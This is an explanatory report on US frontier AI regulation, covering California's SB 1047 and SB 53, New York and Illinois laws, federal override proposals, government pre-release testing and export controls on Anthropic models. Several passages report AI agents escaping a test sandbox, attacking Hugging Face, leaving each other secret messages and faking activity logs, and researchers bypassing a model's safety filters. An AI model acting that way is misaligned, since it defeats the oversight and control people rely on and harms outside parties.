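The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so its binding rules on frontier models come mainly from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks like the ones companies promised in Seoul, and the state can fine a company for failing to follow its own framework. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027. All three laws are milder than a California bill that failed in 2024.

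### The bill that California's governor vetoed

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million of computing to train. No released model was then known to have reached that size. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, guard against theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that caused $500 million in damage.

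The California bill also provided for outside checks by requiring statements of compliance, reports of safety incidents, and an auditor's report that the attorney general could read without redactions.

OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set rules on frontier AI because they affected national security. Google and Meta also objected. Meta's main concern was that companies would stop publishing model weights if they were liable for what other people did with them. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said California should probably pass the bill.

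Anthropic offered its support if Wiener changed the bill, and he accepted several of its requests that August. The main amendments were these:

- The attorney general could seek penalties only after a company's carelessness had caused harm or an imminent threat.
- A proposed state agency for frontier models became a smaller board.
- Developers no longer had to certify their safety plans under penalty of perjury.
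- Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that it would not happen.
- Anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting another company's model was exempt.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. OpenAI still opposed the bill in its letter, which came after the amendments. Eight of California's members of Congress also wrote to Newsom to oppose the bill, calling the risks "hypothetical", according to an article two years later in Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

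Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that strict requirements could burden California's leading AI companies and that the bill ignored smaller models that might prove just as dangerous (Michigan Public, 2024). The second objection is hard to reconcile with the law he signed a year later, which also covers only very large models and puts most of its duties on companies with large revenues. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, responded that most of the bill amounted to requiring companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. The later law kept those requirements.

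### What SB 53 took from the companies

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, kept the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", those that also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The bill drew on the companies' own practice. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes a finding that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

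| Subject | Company practice before the law | Duty under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Twelve companies had published one and could drop it at any time | Publish one on ten set topics, follow it and review it every year |
| Changes to the framework | Some companies explained their changes and others did not | Publish any material change, with a reason, within 30 days |
| New models | Leading developers published "system cards" with test results | Publish a report by the release date, with summaries of risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' role |
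| Models in use inside the company | No regular reports to the state | Send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months |
| Accidents | Companies chose whether to disclose them | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| Staff who raise concerns | Companies set their own policies | Do not silence or punish them, and give them an anonymous internal channel |
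| Outside assessors | Companies chose whether to use them | Describe the company's approach to using them |

A system card counts as the required report on a new model, so companies that already published detailed ones had little to add. The duties in the lower half of the table added more. Companies must now give California's Office of Emergency Services information about unreleased models, which they previously had no duty to do. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

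The whistleblower rules cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. Employees with other jobs have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

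"Catastrophic" here covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Helping a thousand criminals commit small frauds would not qualify.

Amendments in the legislature weakened parts of the bill. According to a California Legislature analysis, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, took contractors out of the whistleblower protections, excused false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and kept risk assessments of internal models out of public view. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm. One change strengthened the bill by lowering the number of deaths that counts as a catastrophe,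 which an earlier version described by the California State Assembly had set at 100. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the weakening to industry pushback.

### A fine for breaking one's own rules

The penalty clause makes the most important legal change. A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Previously, a state that wanted to punish a broken safety promise would probably have had to argue that the promise had misled customers. Now the breach itself is grounds for a fine, although only the attorney general can bring the case.

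The law leaves the content of the promise almost entirely to the company. A developer must describe its approach to thresholds, safeguards, security and other required topics, but the bill prescribes no particular standards, according to the Assembly's analysis. Suppose one company promises to test every new model for 30 days and another promises to test "as appropriate". If both test for ten days, only the first has clearly broken the law. The clause therefore gives companies a reason to make vague promises, which were already common in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded.

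A company can also change its framework, and it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It could therefore loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule and explain the change afterwards. The explanation is still useful, but the law would not have stopped xAI from deleting the thresholds that Grok 4 had passed.

Companies can also decide which of their promises carry a legal penalty. Anthropic, like OpenAI, keeps its legal and voluntary rules separate. In December 2025 it published a compliance framework for SB 53 and left its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. This is sensible from a lawyer's point of view, but a reader who finds that Anthropic broke a promise in the better-known scaling policy has to work out whether the law covers it.

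The $1 million fine is small. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, it is about 0.2% of that revenue, far below the EU's maximum of 3% or more. OpenAI's search of its own logs cost more than $1 million every two days. The fine matters mainly because customers and other regulators would notice that a court had found a company broke its own safety rules.

### New York and Illinois

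New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill as passed would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed on changes. These removed the ban on release, brought the text much closer to SB 53, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, the same reduction California had made.

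The Paypers, a trade publication on payments, reported in November 2026 that New York had opened registration for the developers that the law covers.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
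| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 1047 would have let the state fine a developer 10% of a model's computing cost, or $10 million for the cheapest model it covered, but only after harm or an imminent threat. New York's shorter reporting deadline will matter to companies everywhere, because a developer that has to report to New York within three days gains little from having fifteen days to report to California.

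Illinois went further with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in July 2026 that the law was the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, two years after those in SB 1047 would have started. A former OpenAI employee quoted in Mission Local thinks SB 1047 would have brought state AI policy forward by about two years, which matches the gap between the audit dates.

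### The first alleged breach

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking that framework and therefore SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

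The group argued that a High rating required safeguards to prevent the model from acting on its own against its developer's wishes, for example by hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when High cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. It judged from indirect tests and its own experts' opinion that the model lacked this autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test.

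The Midas Project answered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Encode co-sponsored SB 53, according to the California Legislature.

OpenAI's reading may be right, but the company explained the rule in the same document that announced the result. It is unclear whether SB 53's good-faith exemption would help, because the exemption covers a company's statements about its risks and compliance, and the penalty for breaking a framework is separate. A court would have to decide what the framework required, and might well rule in the company's favor where the company's own wording was loose.

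The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI nine months later, but his complaint centred on a different event.

### The attack that California did not have to hear about

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. At a hearing of the Assembly's privacy committee on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

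SB 53 has four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

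The attack on Hugging Face did not kill or injure anyone, which rules out the first and third definitions. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's text is less clear, because it excludes tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was measuring its models' skill at hacking. Mission Local reports that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception meant to evade monitoring. The state could reasonably have concluded that the attack did not show a higher risk of catastrophe, but its officials could also have read the fourth definition to cover the attack.

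The legislature chose this narrow wording, limiting some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The wording leaves much the same gap as the EU's definition of a serious incident.

Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right about reporting, because that bill counted an incident if a model acting on its own demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Calvin went further and told Mission Local that mandatory audits and other duties could have helped prevent such a loss of control. That claim is harder to judge, because an auditor might have found that OpenAI watched its tests too loosely but could easily have missed the unknown software flaw that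 the models used to get out. SB 53 doesn't require audits. Outside researchers could examine the incident only because OpenAI let them, and they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked.

The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The public can check whether a company has posted a framework and a report on each model, but not the rest, because incident reports, internal risk summaries and whistleblower complaints are exempt from California's public records law. The first official summary of incidents, with names removed, is due in January 2027.

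### California sues under older laws

In September, Bonta announced an investigation of the attack, and his office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. He sued on 16 November 2026. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the case rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law, neither of which was written for AI.

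California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, while assuring the public that it kept its experiments under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to the conduct that SB 53 makes punishable.

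The older laws give him more options. SB 53 provides for a fine when a company breaks its framework, but in this case he can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up profits from the alleged violations. The fines are lower, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53. But courts can count many separate violations under the Unfair Competition Law. That law also treats a breach of another statute as a possible "unlawful" practice, so a breach of SB 53 could support a claim under it.

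In the investigation so far, OpenAI has admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly disclosed 27 incidents. Bonta complains that the company otherwise gave him little beyond public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

OpenAI has not yet had to answer these allegations in court. A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Other companies have reported escapes, which supports his point about fairness but does not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

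Other states have also relied on general powers. On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a multistate letter criticising it for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. Such enforcement requires staff who understand the evidence. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" for this purpose.

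### What the companies wanted and what they spent

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. It preferred a federal law but did not think safety could wait for one, and it argued that the bill would stop developers from dropping safety practices to keep up with rivals. This is the prisoner's dilemma again. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want competitors held to rules it already largely followed.

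OpenAI asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat a company as complying with state rules if it had agreed to federal testing or signed the EU's Code of Practice. SB 53 grants a small part of this request by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents, but not a voluntary agreement. Meta called the finished law a step in the right direction.

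By autumn 2026 several companies were asking for more regulation than they had accepted two years earlier. OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, called for a stronger SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) finds that OpenAI now wants every state law to require independent audits, a public framework and incident reports. Google favours annual audits that would at first check whether a company had followed its own process. Meta's main policy statement does not mention outside audits.

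Lobbying spending grew over the same period. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta reported more than $24 million in 2024, though its lobbyists also work on privacy, children's safety and many other issues. These figures exclude state lobbying in California and New York.

Much larger sums have gone into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants one national policy instead of state rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, acting as an individual. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta put $20 million into its own committee for California's state elections.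 On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safety rules.

Employees' political donations do not always match those of their executives. Wiener, who was also running for Congress, received hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Mission Local. The spending shows how much the companies and their investors think is at stake, but it isn't evidence that money changed any particular clause. SB 53's largest concessions came before most of the spending.

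### Whether federal law should override the states

American companies have long argued that fifty sets of AI rules would be unworkable. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the federal government as actively opposing state regulation of frontier AI for fear of slowing development.

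There are good arguments for a single federal law. Only the federal government has the intelligence agencies and classified knowledge needed to judge some weapons risks, and a state cannot negotiate with China. Ro Khanna, one of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he did not regret opposing the bill because federal regulation was the better route. California itself accepted the case for uniform rules within its borders, since SB 53 overrides any city or county law on the catastrophic risks of frontier models.

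The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general. California's and New York's laws now have similar definitions and the same revenue threshold, and a developer can largely comply with both by using one framework and meeting the shorter deadline. Conflicts are more likely over matters such as chatbots for children or discrimination in hiring, where state laws differ much more.

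In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act, which would have set up federal oversight of frontier developers and overridden many state AI laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes the draft's plan for audits by organisations licensed by CAISI, the federal testing centre, with fines of $1 million per violation. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the audits could expose trade secrets.

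Consumer groups objected to the override. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen told Gizmodo (*New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward*) that Congress would take powers from the states and defer to federal frameworks "that do not yet exist". Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far in *Congress Should Do Something*, but thought that its sweeping override would make it do more harm than good as written.

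The sponsors responded by splitting the draft, and on 23 July they introduced its section on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, explains that it would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models, while generally leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. The bill therefore still directly threatened laws like SB 315.

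The companies disagree about whether federal law should override state AI laws. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Anthropic opposes an override unless the federal law is at least as strict as Anthropic's own proposal. OpenAI describes state laws as a bridge to a national standard and would reserve national security and highly technical reviews for the federal government. Google has taken no explicit position, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has criticised the current patchwork as lacking "transparent or complete rules".

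By December 2026, the leading proposals no longer included the override of state laws. Transformer reported on 4 December that three proposals were before Congress and that none would displace stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | Distinctive features |
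|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | One Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for what models do unintentionally to others, and possible limits on how fast abilities grow |

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

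Deciding which law is "stronger" may be difficult. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the June draft with the state laws and finds that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, so it might have covered the attack on Hugging Face. But the definition left out models that deceive their developers, which the state laws include. If a federal law kept this definition, it would be stronger than SB 53 in one respect and weaker in another, and a company could argue in court about which rule applied.

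None of the three proposals had become law by early December. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

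## Government testing of models before release

American officials were already testing frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers while Congress debated whether to require such testing. The arrangement stopped looking voluntary in June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models off the market and OpenAI, at the government's request, released its next model only to a short list of customers. Critics on the left and the right concluded that the United States now had a licensing system for AI, but the White House denied it.

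### What testers need from a company

In pre-deployment testing, a government or another outside body examines a model before its public release. Testers depend on the developer for access, because an unreleased model normally runs only on computers the developer controls.

Government testers also need more than the product that customers will get. If a model refuses a dangerous request, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusal. Developers therefore often give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, the federal standards institute that houses CAISI. Testers still need the finished version to check whether its safeguards work.

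The developer's engineers can help testers get the best performance from a model and explain odd results. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington while CAISI tested its GPT-5.6 model.

Giving testers enough time is harder because companies keep changing a model until shortly before release, so results from an early version may not apply to the final one. In August 2026 officials encouraged companies to share models that were as close to release as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). But the later testers get a model, the less time its developer has to fix what they find without delaying the launch.

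Companies also take a risk when they share information about their models with the government. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that officials may ask probing questions about a model's design and training data, and that attackers may target the government systems that hold the answers.

### Voluntary testing in the United States and Britain

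OpenAI and Anthropic made the first American testing agreements in August 2024, with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that they did not provide for publishing the results. After the institute became CAISI, it renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk.

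On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part.

The count shows that companies cooperated regularly, but it doesn't measure what the testing achieved. NIST did not list the models or say how many evaluations took place before release. It credited the agreements with supporting "voluntary product improvements" without describing any, so an outsider can't tell whether CAISI's findings ever delayed or changed a model.

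In early June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75*. That leaves outsiders to rely on companies' accounts of the results. Later that month, for example, Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested its newest safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This may be accurate, but a company has less reason to report a poor result.

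The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models before release, and companies take part voluntarily. In the weeks before Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, for example, the institute helped test the model's safeguards. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a briefing by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, describes the British government's role as more institutionalised than the American one.

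### How a 90-day review became 30 days

The Trump administration revoked Biden's AI order in 2025, but returned to the subject of testing after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. The model was so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with Wall Street chief executives to warn them about the model.

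A draft order gave the government 90 days to review a model, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May in front of technology executives, but he cancelled the event because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March, reportedly helped persuade him to wait. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says Sacks dropped his opposition once the review period fell to 30 days.

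Trump signed the order on 2 June without a ceremony, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised it. The shorter period was a bigger gain for the industry than some companies had expected.

The text of Executive Order 14409, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process with three main parts:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using classified tests of its hacking abilities.
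2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the review period of up to 30 days ends when the trusted partners get the model. News reports often described it as a review before public release. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves.

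The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The section therefore gives officials no new power to license models, but another clause preserves any powers that departments already have under other laws. A third clause prevents anyone from using the order to assert rights against the government in court, so a developer whose review lasted 40 days could not sue to enforce the 30-day limit.

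Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of its existing powers against Anthropic.

### The export controls on Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. It released Fable 5 to the public with filters that blocked most requests related to hacking.

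At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government order barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

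Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It argued that a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt almost every new frontier model. Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls.

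This is good evidence that Amazon's finding was harmless in itself, but it does not fully address the government's concern. Fable's safeguards kept its users from accessing the abilities of Mythos, so an official could reasonably treat a minor bypass as a warning of more serious ones. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that Amazon's findings convinced officials that more serious bypasses were coming soon.

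Anthropic answered that it had deliberately set the filters to block a lot of harmless work, so a trick could get past the outermost filter without reaching anything dangerous. Nobody had found a method that unlocked the model's hacking abilities in general, although Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. The underlying disagreement was about how much evidence of a future failure should justify a recall, and the two sides had no agreed standard for deciding.

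Accounts of what happened before the controls also conflict. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable with the government, which approved its release. An official told Axios, as quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Both accounts could be true if different offices were involved or if officials changed their minds.

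The difference matters to other companies. If Anthropic had approval, that approval offered little protection. If it had instead refused a request to wait, the controls look more like a penalty for refusing.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day, 19 days after withdrawing it. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

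### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after showing it to officials for about a month. It had expected to stagger the release, but not to have the government approve each customer. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that about 20 companies got access at first, all with the government's approval. OpenAI described this more mildly, saying it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government.

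OpenAI objected publicly but complied, accepting the limits as the quickest route to a wider release. It said such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and from the people who defend computer systems. The company also judged that GPT-5.6 did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking.

After further tests by CAISI and meetings with officials, OpenAI announced on 7 July that the model would be available to everyone on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had given a "green light". A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted". The official said decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

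| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with officials before release | Joint testing of safeguards | Previews over about a month |
| Government action | Export controls three days after release | Request for a limited release |
| Who could use the model | Nobody | About 20 companies at first |
| Time before full access | 19 days | 13 days |
| What came before full access | A new filter, CAISI tests and new promises to the government | More CAISI tests and meetings |

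### The unpublished framework

Trump's order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework with AI developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and the White House said it had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the framework with a group of companies on 4 August but did not plan to publish it.

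People briefed on the meetings described the framework's main points to Axios. It applies to models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Models with published weights are exempt. Officials from several agencies carry out a 30-day review, during which the developer has to store the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log who does.

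That exemption leaves a large gap. Researchers have reproduced Mythos-style searches for software flaws with models anyone can download, according to an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, cited by PPC Land. Reviewing such a model is less useful after publication, when nobody can recall the copies, which is a reason to review it beforehand. The administration may have exempted these models more to promote American open models than because their risks differ, but this is hard to judge without the text.

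The White House had some reason to keep the tests secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on a test it knew in advance, and a list of tests might also help attackers. But this does not explain why the rules are secret too. De Mooy (2026) observes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government has long published the encryption strength or chip performance that triggers export rules, while keeping its assessment methods classified. With published thresholds, a developer could predict whether a rule would apply to its product.

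Secrecy may also weaken the programme. Companies that missed the briefing might not volunteer for a review they know little about, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told Nolan (2026) that AI oversight belonged in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the reviews. That month, the two sides agreed on which documents the government would look for. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them.

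The withheld records include a seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One of the legal exemptions the government claimed for it covers classified information. In August, however, a White House official had defended the decision not to publish by saying that officials did not have to "broadcast" everything unclassified.

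### Whether this amounts to licensing

In a normal licensing system, a law forbids an activity without permission, the conditions are public, and applicants can appeal a refusal. Congress has passed no such law for AI models, but the critics claim that companies now need permission in practice.

The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the arrangement the functional equivalent of a licensing regime. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls it "de facto involuntary licensing", a description its author first used when Trump signed the order, before the controls on Anthropic. The essay adds that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to qualify. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, criticised the approach as "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

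They agree even though they want different things. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. AEI, a free-market think tank, opposes government vetting before release because it could protect established companies from new competitors. The James Madison Institute, a conservative group, warns that an administration with a veto over releases could demand unrelated concessions, including limits on free speech.

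The administration's account fits the text of the order and, to some extent, the treatment of OpenAI, which received a request it could in principle have refused. It fits Anthropic's case badly, because Anthropic was required to get permission, whatever the legal form of that requirement. From 12 to 30 June, the company could not legally give any foreign national access to Fable without the Commerce Department's consent. Lutnick used the word "approve", and Anthropic wrote of the government's "approval" for restoring Mythos 5.

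The word "licensing" fits other developers less well. Developers of open models are exempt from the review, and many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside it. The evidence shows that the government controlled two companies' releases for a few weeks in the summer of 2026, but not that every frontier developer now needs permission. The framework's secrecy makes it hard to find out whether they do.

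The security case for some power of this kind is strong, and several critics accept it. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, a government has good reason to examine it before criminals can use it. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Anthropic believes that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI made its own proposals for mandatory testing on the day Trump signed the order. The better objection is therefore that the government acted without published criteria or a clear way to appeal.

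### What "voluntary" means when refusal may be costly

A company can freely decline a programme if it loses only the programme's benefits, though those benefits can be large. Levi and colleagues warn that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or become trusted partners. This is ordinary pressure that any large customer can apply.

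Developers had recently seen the government punish an AI company. In February 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center notes that a federal judge found the label unconstitutional. Allies of the administration deny that this dispute influenced the export controls. Even if they are right, other companies could not have known that when officials asked them to delay a model.

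OpenAI seems to have cooperated partly by choice and partly under pressure. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said that OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models. Fear of being treated like Anthropic therefore can't explain why OpenAI began to cooperate, but it could help explain why the company accepted much stricter terms than it had expected. OpenAI also had another reason to accept them, since it wanted to help shape a lasting process. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model".

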